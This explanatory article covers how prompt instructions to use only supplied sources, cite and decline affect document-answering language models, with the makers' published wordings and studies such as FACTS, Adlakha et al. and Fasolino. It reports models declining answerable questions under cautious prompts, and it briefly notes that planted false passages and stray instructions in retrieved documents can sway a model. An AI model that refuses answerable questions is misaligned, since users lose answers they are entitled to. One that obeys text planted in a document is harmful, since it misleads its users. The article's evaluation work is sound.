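# Prompt instructions for grounding, citing and declining: what each achieves and where it fails

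## How applications answer from documents, and the four instructions they give

Many organisations use language models to answer questions from a set of documents, such as a staff handbook or a bank's terms and conditions. The application's developer usually gives the model four instructions along with the documents: use only these sources, do not use outside knowledge, cite a source after each claim, and say so when the sources do not answer the question. These instructions are meant to keep the answers *grounded*, meaning that the sources support them, and to let readers check them.

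The instructions are a few lines of plain English and are easy to add. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, three of the largest makers of language models, all publish wording for them. Models don't always follow the instructions, and the failures are easy to miss because an answer that breaks them usually reads just like one that follows them.

### Models, prompts and own knowledge

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next *token* is. Tokens are words or fragments of words, about four characters long on average. Google's *Prompt design strategies* gives the example "The dog jumped over the", where the model might give "fence" a probability of 0.77, "ledge" 0.12 and "blanket" 0.03. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer ends. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice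 is. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token.

The probabilities come from training. The maker runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are good. Afterwards the model can name the capital of France without being given a document. A model's *own knowledge* is what it learned in training and can state without a source. Papers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the parameters. The model has no reliable record of where this knowledge came from, and the knowledge goes out of date. Google suggests telling one of its models, Gemini 3 Flash, that its knowledge ends in January 2025 and that the year is now 2026.

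The *prompt* is all the text that the model receives before it starts to write. It usually begins with a *system prompt*, which the developer writes once and the application puts at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the one used in the Claude apps, which supplies the current date, for example, and encourages the model to format code in a certain way. The user's question follows. In an application that answers from documents, the prompt must also contain the documents, or the relevant parts of them.

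### How the passages reach the model

An organisation's documents are often too long to put into every prompt, so the application cuts them into passages beforehand. When a user asks a question, the application searches for the passages closest to the question in wording or meaning. It puts those few into the prompt, and the model then writes an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If the search misses the right passage, that passage won't be in the prompt, however good the instructions are.

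OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* describes two ways to supply a model with passages to cite. The model can call a search tool while it works, or the application can fetch the passages first and insert them into the prompt. Either way, each passage needs a stable label, such as "file0" or "block5", so that the model can cite it. One sample is an employee handbook with a title, a web address, a date and three numbered lines, the first of which allows remote work up to three days a week. OpenAI recommends labelling blocks of text rather than whole documents or single lines. A label for the whole handbook would not show the reader where to look, and exact lines are harder for models to cite.

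Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to wrap each document in tags that name its source, and to put long documents near the top of the prompt, above the question. This layout does not check whether the documents are true. Google's *Generate grounded answers with RAG* describes the text that a developer supplies with a request as "considered to be factual" for that request.

An example from Google shows how supplying a text can change a model's answer. A user asks what to do about a Google Wifi router whose light is slowly blinking yellow. Without a document, the model gives generic advice that starts with unplugging the modem and restarting everything. When Google adds the router's troubleshooting guide and the instruction "Respond with only the text provided", the model replies with the guide's advice for that light, which is to check the Ethernet cable and make sure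 both devices are on. The second answer is clearly better, but Google added the guide and the instruction together, so the example doesn't show how much the instruction contributed.

### An example: the staff-leave question

Suppose a company's assistant retrieves two passages from the staff handbook.

> Passage A: Staff get 25 days of leave a year.
>
> Passage B: Staff may carry over unused leave with a manager's approval.

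An employee asks how much leave they get and how many days they can carry over. Passage A answers the first question. Passage B permits carrying leave over on one condition, but neither passage says how many days. However, the model was trained on many staff handbooks, where a five-day limit is common.

An answer that followed all four instructions would give the 25 days and cite A, give the rule about approval and cite B, and then add that the documents do not state how many days an employee can carry over. A model might instead answer that the employee gets 25 days and can carry over up to five if their manager approves. That answer is plausible and may even be true of this company, but neither passage supports the figure of five.

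### What the makers recommend

The makers' wordings differ more than one might expect, as the short extracts in the table below show. Anthropic's come from *Reduce hallucinations* (a hallucination is a statement that is false or contradicts the supplied text). Google wrote its wordings for the Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's wordings on drafting and missing evidence come from its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, and its two on citations come from *Citation Formatting*.

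| Instruction | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source restriction: answer only from the sources | "rely only on the facts that are directly mentioned in that context" | "using only information from these product briefs and market reports" | in drafts, use "retrieved or provided facts" for concrete claims |
| Outside-knowledge ban: use nothing known from training | "You must not access or utilize your own knowledge or common sense" | use the documents "and not its general knowledge" | "Never cite outside knowledge or outside authorities" |
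| Citation instruction: mark the source of each claim | "Cite sources." | "find a direct quote from the documents that supports it" | "Place citations at the end of the supported sentence" |
| Declining instruction: say when the sources give no answer | "you must state that the information is not available" | say "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this" | "if evidence is missing, ask for the smallest missing field" |

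OpenAI's ban is narrower than the other two because it forbids only *citing* outside knowledge. A model that told the employee "up to five days" without a citation would have complied with the ban's wording. Google's ban covers any use of the model's own knowledge, and even common sense.

Google also gives conflicting advice about inference. Its strict clause, quoted in the table, goes on to tell the model not to "assume or infer from the provided facts". Google includes that clause in its Gemini 3 guide for Vertex AI, its cloud service, a few paragraphs after warning that a broad "do not infer" can make the model fail at basic arithmetic or at combining facts from different parts of a document. The wording it recommends there tells the model to calculate and deduce from the text, and adds "Do not introduce external information". Suppose the employee has taken 22 days and asks how many are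 left. The recommended wording encourages the model to subtract. Under the strict clause, the model should arguably reply that the information is not available, since no passage contains the number three.

Anthropic recommends having the model check its citations after it drafts the text. The model looks for a quotation to support each claim, removes any claim that has none, and leaves empty brackets in its place. In the leave example, this step should remove the five days. OpenAI focuses more on citation format. It recommends opening and closing each citation with special characters that ordinary text does not contain, because these closely match the markers in its models' training, and it warns that unfamiliar formats lead to more citation errors.

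OpenAI leaves most of the wording for missing evidence to the developer. The line in the table comes from a customer-service sample, where it makes sense to ask the user for a missing detail. An employee who wants to know the carry-over limit cannot supply it, so the model has to decline, meaning it says that the answer is not available. OpenAI also warns, unlike the other two makers, that absence of evidence should not automatically become a factual "no". Telling the employee that they cannot carry over any days would be as unsupported as telling them that they can carry over five.

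Among the model makers, Anthropic makes the strongest claims for these instructions. It says that permission to admit uncertainty "can drastically reduce false information", that quoting first reduces hallucinations, and that citations make an answer auditable. Google presents its clause as a way to keep the model closer to the supplied context. OpenAI says that reliable citations build trust and help readers verify an answer. None of them gives figures. "Drastically" may well be right, but a developer cannot tell from it whether false statements fall by half or by nine tenths, or how many good answers the model withholds as a result.

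The guides for the models of late 2026 add little on this subject. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, still recommends having the model pull out relevant quotations before it works on long documents. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* has no section on grounding or citations, but it reports that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than OpenAI's earlier models and is more sensitive to the text it is given. This should help a document assistant follow the four instructions, but a stray instruction inside a retrieved document may also sway the model more.

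### Why an instruction influences and does not enforce

To a person, "do not use outside knowledge" is a rule. To a language model it is more text. The instruction, the passages, the question and the answer so far all go into the same calculation, and what comes out is again a list of probabilities for the next token:

P(next token | instructions, passages, question, answer so far)

Changing the instructions changes the probabilities of the text a model produces. The change is useful because of a further stage of training, in which developers show the model examples of instructions with good responses and reward responses that comply. After enough of this training, text that follows the instruction is much more likely than text that ignores it, though still not certain.

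The leave question can illustrate the effect with invented figures. The model has written that the employee can carry over leave with a manager's approval, and is about to continue the sentence. Without any instruction, "up to five days" might have a probability of 0.6. With the ban and the declining instruction in the prompt, it might fall to 0.05, while "but the documents give no number" becomes more likely. Even after this large drop, an application that answered a thousand such questions a week would tell about fifty employees that their limit was five days.

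Developers found early on that telling a model to use only the supplied documents didn't always work. In *Restrict GPT-3 Q&A to the passage*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one complained that GPT-3 kept answering from outside the text file despite the instruction "Only use the below documents" and a temperature of zero. Another, in *How to prevent GPT-3.5 from referencing knowledge from its training*, reported that the model occasionally used outside knowledge even though the prompt included retrieved documents and explicitly banned it.

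Changing the temperature setting could not have fixed the wrong answer. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token, and if that token comes from the model's own knowledge, the program just gives the same wrong answer more consistently. Google now advises against lowering the temperature at all for Gemini 3, because this can cause looping and worse reasoning.

The makers describe prompting in similarly modest terms. Google's *Understand prompt design* says a careful prompt can "influence the model". OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* calls the work "a mix of art and science", because the same prompt can produce different outputs. The position of an instruction can also matter, whereas a rule in ordinary software works the same on any line, as long as the program runs it. Google tells Vertex AI customers to put prohibitions last, because the model may drop one that comes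 too early in a complex request. But elsewhere Google tells developers to put essential constraints in the system prompt or at the very beginning.

Anthropic is most explicit about the difference between guiding a model and enforcing a rule where money is involved. It supplies a block of text instructing Claude not to send payments, but states that the block "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything". For enforcement, Anthropic points to the software around the model, which can require a person to approve each call to a tool that can move money. If the model must never pay, the application can leave out such tools, so that the model cannot make a payment whatever it writes.

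A developer can withhold documents by leaving them out of the prompt, but the model's own knowledge is harder to withhold. Google's clause forbids the model to "access" that knowledge, but the application has no setting that turns it off while keeping the model's ability to read English and understand what carrying over leave means. The parameters that make five days a likely number are part of the same network that provides this ability.

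## What it means for an answer to be grounded

In the staff-leave example, the "five days" would be ungrounded even if that were the company's real limit, because support and truth are separate properties. People often confuse both with two other properties.

### Support, truth, applicability and use

A claim is *supported* if the supplied sources back it, and *true* if it matches the facts. A source *applies* if it concerns the person, year and place in the question. The model *used* a source if that source led it to the claim. Each row of the table below changes some detail of the company, the handbook or the model.

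| Case | Supported? | True? | Source applies? | Source used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You get 25 days." Passage A is correct and the model took the figure from it. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "You can carry over five days." That is the company's limit, but neither passage gives it. | No | Yes | No source | No |
| "You get 25 days." Passage A has a misprint and the real figure is 28. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
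| "Full-time staff get 25 days." Passage A covers only full-time staff, and the employee works part-time. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "You get 25 days." The model would have guessed 25 anyway and added the citation afterwards. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An answer is grounded if the sources support its claims, whatever the other columns contain. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) calls one mismatch "correct but ungrounded", as with the five days, and another "grounded but incorrect", as with the misprinted 25.

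The part-time case is easy to miss because the answer is true and has a source, so *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) treats truth and scope as separate conditions. Readers cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model used a source. Finding out takes an experiment, such as removing the passage to see if the answer changes.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) calls a supported statement *attributable to identified sources*, or AIS. A statement s is AIS if a "generic hearer" would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s", where P is the part of the source that the system offers for s. "According to Passage A, staff get 25 days of leave a year" passes this test, while "According to Passage B, staff can carry over up to five days" fails it.

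The rater must first work out what the statement means in context. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "25 years old", the rater tests the full statement that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" was released. Rashkin and colleagues asked raters whether an answer was understandable before showing them the source, because people who can see the source tend to forgive an unclear answer.

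Rashkin and colleagues instruct raters to fail a whole answer if any part of it is unsupported, or if its wording misleads, leaves out important context or changes even a slight detail. Raters do not judge whether the source itself is right, which is left to a separate check.

No real person is a generic hearer. People differ in what they already know, and so in what they think follows from a passage.

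### Strict and lenient readings

Arithmetic on figures in the source is the easiest of the hard cases. If the employee has taken 22 days, "you have three left" follows from Passage A and the question. Rashkin and colleagues accept such steps, since Harrison's age has to be calculated from two dates. But a sum can depend on an unstated assumption. In another of their examples, the source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The addition is right, but the reader must know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema edition.

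Unit conversion works the same way. Converting kilometres to miles needs only a fixed constant, but converting 25 days of leave to "five weeks" assumes a five-day working week, which neither passage mentions and which is wrong for some part-time staff.

An inference can seem obvious and still go beyond the text. Passage B allows staff to carry over leave with a manager's approval, and most readers would conclude that they can't do it without approval. A strict reader would object that the passage doesn't rule out another route, such as a request to the personnel department. Filling in a definition that the source takes for granted also goes beyond the text. Passage A refers only to "leave", which almost certainly means paid annual leave, not sick leave. But the model would be guessing if it said whether the 25 days include public holidays, because employers differ on that.

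A summary can go beyond its source by strengthening a hedged statement. For example, "You can carry over your unused leave" omits the need for approval. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, found that this was the main failure left once models had been told to stay within the supplied material. One model turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into "No", and "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". Mohammadi's scoring rules count strengthening as an unsupported claim, along with any added fact, even a true or hedged one. They allow paraphrases that keep the meaning and advice that states no fact.

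Strict readings are easier to apply consistently, but they reject useful answers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Google benchmark, gives two of its three judges a prompt that forbids world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". It also leaves out tasks that need mathematics or complex reasoning, so it avoids many of the hard cases. RAGAS, a widely used scoring tool, is stricter still in practice. When Mohammadi tried it on 20 answers, it counted arithmetic on supplied figures as unsupported, and did the same with the statement "I don't have that information". It gave none of the 20 full marks, although Mohammadi had judged five of them clean. A developer who tuned an assistant to score well on such a tool would teach it to avoid simple arithmetic, such as subtracting 22 from 25.

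Lenient readings have the opposite problem. They allow an unstated step to rely on the model's own knowledge, where the reader can't see it. A reasonable compromise is to accept any step the reader could redo from the sources and the question, and to require the answer to state any other assumption, as in "25 days, which is five weeks if you work five days a week".

### What an ideal system would do with each kind of source

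The right response also depends on what the application is for. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) sets out ideal behaviour for different kinds of passage. The system should follow a relevant passage, even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. Adding distracting text should not change the answer. If the passage is irrelevant, the system should answer as it would closed-book, with no sources. If the model can answer the question from its own knowledge, it should therefore give the correct answer.

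This last rule suits a general assistant, but it conflicts with the ban on outside knowledge. A handbook assistant that receives an irrelevant passage should decline, even if it could answer correctly from its training. That correct answer would meet Shaier and colleagues' desiderata but fail a test of the four instructions, so a published score is hard to interpret without knowing which standard the researchers used.

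### How researchers measure groundedness

Human ratings are the usual standard for judging whether an answer is grounded, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators and had five of them judge each example.

Most evaluations now use a program that checks for *entailment*. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage has to accept the claim. The program splits the answer into separate claims, compares each with the sources and computes

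groundedness = supported claims / all claims in the answer

Suppose the assistant tells the employee that they get 25 days, that carrying leave over needs approval, and that the limit is five days. Two of the three claims have support, so the score is 0.67. Some judges use finer labels. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes AttrScore, which separates claims that go beyond the source from claims that contradict it. The FACTS benchmark is stricter than the formula and fails the whole response if any claim lacks support.

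The judge may be a small model trained for entailment or a large language model with a prompt, and both make mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that a small entailment model often rejected short answers that did follow from the preceding reasoning. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) compared large judges with human raters on 320 responses, and the raters had marked about 79% of these as grounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the raters on 76% of responses and GPT-5 on 72%, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed more often than either. The benchmark uses these two because they catch more of the ungrounded responses, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still caught only about half of them and GPT-5 only about two thirds.

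Newer judges disagree with each other too. Mohammadi had two Anthropic models score the same answers, which Claude Haiku 4.5 had written under an instruction to use only the supplied material. Haiku flagged an added or strengthened claim in 2% of the parts that the material covered, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged one in 17%. Haiku's lower rate could reflect leniency or a preference for its own writing. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges scored their own models' answers about 3% higher on average, so they average the scores of several judges.

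A planted false passage tests whether a model follows the source or its own knowledge when the two disagree, which entailment judges can't test. The experimenter changes the answer in a passage and asks the question again. If the model gives the altered answer, it followed the passage, and if it gives the original one, it probably relied on its own knowledge. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built 99,094 such samples by replacing named people, places and other entities with others of the same type.

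Whether following the passage counts as success depends on the property being tested. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) found that small models repeated a planted false name 66% to 69% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Setiawan treats this as a failure because the models should have declined to answer. If the prompt only required them to answer from the passage, the same answers would be grounded.

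### Why a single score can mislead

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 250 medical questions. Its answers scored about 0.90 for faithfulness with retrieved passages and 0.978 without them. Bal and Puhan point out that the higher score is an artefact, because without passages the answers had nothing to contradict.

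Declining can also raise a score in a less obvious way. Each response has one of four outcomes: correct, misled (the wrong answer that a misleading source supports), declined, or other (any other wrong answer). The invented figures below compare two versions of a prompt on 100 questions, all of which the sources answer.

| Outcome | Original prompt | More cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 55 |
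| Misled | 15 | 6 |
| Declined | 5 | 35 |
| Other | 10 | 4 |

Suppose that only the "other" answers contain unsupported claims. The share of responses free of such claims then rises from 90% to 96%, although 15 fewer people get the right answer. That share also includes the misled answers, because a source does support them. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) uses a fairer formula, which gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so a model can't earn a high score just by declining. But both prompts score 0.45 on that formula. A bank might prefer the cautious version and a shop the original, and they need to see all four numbers to choose.

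*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared three commercial products. When they answered, all three were right 97% to 98% of the time, but their rates of declining to answer differed by a factor of more than fifty.

A model can also score well by giving little information. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026), models explained Formula 1 race decisions using timing data from which a program could list every relevant fact. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest share of supported claims, 0.89, but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts. It ranked last of six models when coverage counted as much as support. The FACTS benchmark guards against the worst cases by failing evasive responses, such as one that explains a fall in revenue only by stating that the company "faced challenges". In the benchmark's first version, this rule lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved the top model to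 second place.

Answers sorted into the four outcomes still need a check for support, because a correct answer from the model's own knowledge goes in the "correct" row even if the model ignored the sources. The results should also separate questions that can be answered from the sources from those that can't, because declining is a success only when the sources lack the answer.

### From Adlakha et al. to newer evaluations

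*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2024) was an early paper to measure whether an answer is correct separately from whether the passage provided supports it. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia. When they asked where One Direction was from, GPT-3.5 gave London, which the passage supported, and added Mullingar, which was correct but unsupported. Human raters checked 544 answers the models wrote with the right passage in the prompt, and found 85.3% fully supported, 9% partly supported and 5.7% unsupported.

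Adlakha and colleagues also reported a trade-off between matching the reference answers and keeping to the passage. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5's answers contained 58% of the words in the reference answers, against 54% for Flan-T5, an older Google model. But only 65.5% of the words in GPT-3.5's answers appeared in the passage, compared with 94% for Flan-T5. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because counting shared words penalises a model for paraphrasing, and the measure correlated only moderately with the human ratings (about 0.5, where 1 is perfect).

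Adlakha and colleagues also tested an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the passages lacked the answer. GPT-3.5 declined 98% of the time when the passage was irrelevant, but it also declined 47% of the time when the passage was the right one. Llama 2 declined 58% of the time with the right passage. Both models would have looked excellent in a test with only irrelevant passages, so Adlakha and colleagues urged researchers to report correctness, faithfulness and declining separately.

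The models are long out of date, but newer evaluations build on the design. Mohammadi scores each part of a three-part question separately, so a model can get credit for answering one part and declining another. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask each question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a nearly identical passage that lacks it. They also count how often a model gives the right answer without the evidence, which suggests it drew on its own knowledge. The best of their 39 open models answered correctly 78% of the time with the evidence and declined 83% of the time without it, but it did both for the same question only 64% of the time.

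## "Use only the provided sources": what the restriction achieves

The source restriction tells a model to answer only from the supplied passages. When those passages contain the answer, the model will often give the same answer without the instruction. The restriction matters mostly when they don't, because it can replace an answer from the model's own knowledge, right or wrong, with a statement that the answer is not available.

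The cleanest test is to ask a model the same questions with and without the instruction, but researchers rarely test the restriction alone. Most strict prompts also ban outside knowledge or tell the model what to say when the answer is missing, so the results show the combined effect.

### Asking for "Bob's opinion"

In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether wording alone could keep a model to a passage. Their baseline prompt contained only the passage and the question. One variant added "based on the given text" to the question, and another began with a short instruction. A third presented the passage as a statement by a narrator called Bob and asked the question "in Bob's opinion". They reasoned that a model can answer a factual question from memory, but has to read what Bob said to report his opinion.

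In the first test, the researchers altered the passages. In one, Bosco replaced Lady Gaga as the star of the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. They kept only questions that the model could answer correctly closed-book, and computed

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + altered answers)

A model that always follows the passage scores zero. The second test used 113 multiple-choice news questions with "I don't know" as an option, and the supplied web pages lacked the answer to 50 of them. The third test used the original, unaltered passages. The table shows GPT-3.5's results.

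| Prompt | Altered passage: memorisation ratio | Answer missing: chose "I don't know" | Unaltered passage: gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2% | 30.6% | 92.1% |
| "based on the given text" | 16.6% | 65.3% | not reported |
| Short instruction | 17.7% | 81.6% | not reported |
| "in Bob's opinion" | 11.0% | 83.3% | 91.3% |
| Bob's opinion and instruction | 9.1% | 87.8% | 90.5% |

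The prompt's wording made a large difference when the passage was altered or lacked the answer, and very little when the passage was unaltered and contained the answer. GPT-3.5 answered every answerable news question correctly under all five prompts, so it had not simply become more cautious. One of the short instructions was "read the given information and answer the corresponding question", which doesn't forbid anything. Directing the model to the passage seems to have been enough to produce much of the gain.

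Worked examples in the prompt could help or harm. Examples based on altered passages lowered the best prompt's ratio to 3.0%. But ordinary, true examples raised the baseline's ratio from 35.2% to 53.3%, perhaps because the model could have answered them without reading the passages. A developer who adds sample questions about well-known facts may weaken the restriction.

The combined prompt worked less well on Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model, which chose "I don't know" for only 36.7% of the questions whose answer was missing. Adding worked examples raised this to 91.8%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 88.7% to 43.5%.

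In *Grounding LLMs to In-prompt Instructions*, Addlesee (2024) tested models on healthcare and finance information that they could not have seen in training. A prompt named "Jodie" improved accuracy by as much as 28%, and by 12% on average. These tests are closer to a company assistant's work than altered trivia is. But a model that has never seen the facts can't recall them, so the result doesn't show what is lost by restricting a model that does know the answer.

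### When the passages contain the answer

Later studies find a larger drop in accuracy on answerable questions than Zhou and colleagues did, though mostly with prompts that also tell the model how to decline. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) compared two prompts on questions where the correct document was present. Every model was less accurate with the prompt that specified what to return when evidence was missing, probably because models use a ready-made fallback too often.

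The same work shows that a prompt instruction can distort experimental results. Earlier experiments had suggested that adding random documents to the prompt made answers more accurate, but the improvement disappeared for most models when the prompt did not tell them to return "NO-RES" if uncertain.

In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), three OpenAI models fabricated answers to 30% to 50% of the items when they had no instruction to abstain. With the instruction, the rate fell to 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the two GPT-4o models then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered from the evidence. Wang and colleagues also saw accuracy fall, from 98.92% to 94.82%, when they used a strict prompt and supplied an out-of-scope passage alongside the right one.

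### When the passages are missing or off-topic

The restriction has its largest effect when the prompt supplies no facts to answer from. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) gave six models a strict or a permissive prompt and replaced the facts with the line "No facts are available". It scored the answers with F1, which measures how closely an answer matches the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. On the same questions, the models scored 0.299 with the permissive prompt and 0.035 with the strict one. They scored 0.019 with a second strict prompt, so the effect did not depend on one particular wording.

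According to the paper, these figures do not measure how much the restriction reduces performance when retrieval works. They do matter for measuring the value of retrieval. Under the strict prompts, supplying the facts raised F1 by 0.56 to 0.58, but part of that gain arises because the instruction had pushed the baseline close to zero. Against the permissive baseline of 0.299, the gain would be closer to 0.3.

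The most detailed account of off-topic passages comes from Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to four bits per parameter so that it could run on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. For each question, a search program retrieved three passages from a collection of about 19,600 sentences written for fact-checking research, plus ten passages that Fasolino wrote. The prompt told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". The test set had 49 questions, but 12 were repeats, which left 37 distinct ones. The model answered each of the 49 three times in each of these conditions:

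| What the model received | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| The retrieved passages, unaltered | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passages, and an instruction to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| Three true passages on other topics | 0% | 100% |

With off-topic passages, the model declined in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions closed-book, that is, without any passages. It did slightly better closed-book than with the retrieved passages. It answered eight questions correctly from its own knowledge but not when it had to rely on retrieval. When asked which team the American football player Kaepernick played for, it replied "San Francisco 49ers" closed-book but "Not enough information" with the passages, because the search had missed the relevant one.

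Fasolino concludes that the model obeys the restriction absolutely. The model did so when the passages were on unrelated topics, but the prompt also contained a declining instruction. No condition combined off-topic passages with a permissive prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two instructions or show what the model would have done without either. The six-point advantage of closed-book answering is small (nine runs out of 147), and that condition had to use a different instruction.

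Fasolino then altered the retrieved passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting "not". For example, an altered passage might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. In the table below, "Correct answers lost" is the share of initially correct answers that were no longer correct after the alteration. The other columns cover all answers.

| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Repeated a planted falsehood | Declined |
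|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| One | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| Two | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| Three | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

Fasolino calls the first of these columns the "fooled rate", which is a little misleading because it includes answers that became declines. With all three passages altered, the model lost 72% of its correct answers but repeated a planted falsehood only 15% of the time. More than half of the answers that repeated a falsehood also stated that the context was insufficient, so declining did not mean that the model had rejected the falsehood.

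The 72% figure comes from 105 runs and could plausibly be from about 52% to 92%. The experiment used one small model and automatic scoring that Fasolino had not checked against human judgement. Its questions were about well-known subjects. An earlier version contained a programming error that put an altered passage into the baseline, which was supposed to have none. After rerunning the experiment, Fasolino withdrew that baseline, the headline fall in accuracy, a ranking of the three kinds of alteration and a claim that unsupported answers had become rarer.

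### How well larger models keep to a document

The FACTS Grounding benchmark tests larger models on longer tasks. Its 1,719 prompts each contain a document, a request and a source restriction, such as "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources." One request is to explain how window-washing robots work and what they mean for the people who clean skyscrapers. The documents average about 2,500 tokens and can run to 32,000. Jacovi and colleagues count any use of outside knowledge as a failure, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document.

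*The FACTS Leaderboard* introduced the second version of this test in December 2025, alongside a closed-book test of difficult factual questions. These are some of the launch scores. The ranking is a year old, and developers have released newer models since.

| Model | Grounded in the document | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
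| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.5% |

Even the best model failed about a quarter of the tasks, though a single unsupported claim is enough to fail one. Newer models sometimes scored lower on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on factual knowledge but scored five points lower on grounding, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 may have gained a little from judging their own answers, but the effect is far too small to explain the differences in scores.

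Vectara, a company that sells document-search software, runs another leaderboard. It replaced its original test with a larger, harder set of documents to challenge the leading models of 2025. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Vectara researchers Tamber, Bao and colleagues, reports that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text, even when the passages are relevant.

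### How much is due to the instruction and how much to training

Every FACTS prompt contains a restriction, so the scores can't show how much the instruction adds. With very similar instructions, scores range from 29% to 74% depending on the model, and most of that difference must come from how the makers built and trained the models. But changing the prompt can also have a large effect. In the experiment with no facts, it cut the same models' score by a factor of more than eight.

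Training also affects how strongly a model responds to an instruction. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, models received questions without evidence. An instruction to abstain made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini decline every time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 62% of the time.

Developers can also train a model to follow passages without an instruction. *Context-DPO* (2024) does this with pairs of responses to a question about an altered passage. If the passage puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, the preferred response places it in Madrid and the rejected one places it in Paris. Training makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's answers that score well. Some of its synthetic passages contradict common sense, so that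 the model can't succeed by relying on what it already knows.

A model trained this way might follow the supplied passages even if the developer deleted the restriction. Someone who tested it only with the restriction in place could easily attribute the training's effect to the instruction. The training is also risky because it rewards the same behaviour that Fasolino counted as repeating a planted falsehood.

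### When retrieval fails

Suppose, with invented figures, that the search finds the right passage for 90 of 100 questions and the model answers all 90 correctly. The restriction makes the model decline the other ten, which it would otherwise answer from its own knowledge. If the questions are about famous people, the model might get eight of those ten right, so the restriction prevents two wrong answers but loses eight correct ones. If they are about one company's leave policy, the model might get only one right, so the restriction prevents nine wrong answers and loses one correct one.

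This would explain why retrieval can look harmful in one study and essential in another. Fasolino's model could already answer most of the questions without retrieval. *CUE-R* (2026) tested another small model, Qwen-3 8B, on 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model answered 58% correctly with retrieved passages and 22% without them.

Whether retrieval improves an answer also varies from question to question. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) compared answers written with and without retrieval. For a Llama model on Natural Questions, always retrieving lowered one quality score from 0.439 to 0.329, although two other scores rose. Choosing the better option for each question would have raised the first score to 0.538. No real system can choose that well, because it would have to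 know in advance which answer will be better. But a restriction that applies to every question rules out answering without retrieval, even when that would give the better answer.

A failed search doesn't always lead the model to decline. If the search returns last year's staff handbook, which gives 23 days of leave instead of 25, the model can comply fully with the restriction and still tell the employee the wrong number. An instruction to decline is unlikely to help. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tested prompts that had the model judge whether the passages contained enough information to answer, and an out-of-date handbook does.

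## Which should win when a source and the model's knowledge conflict

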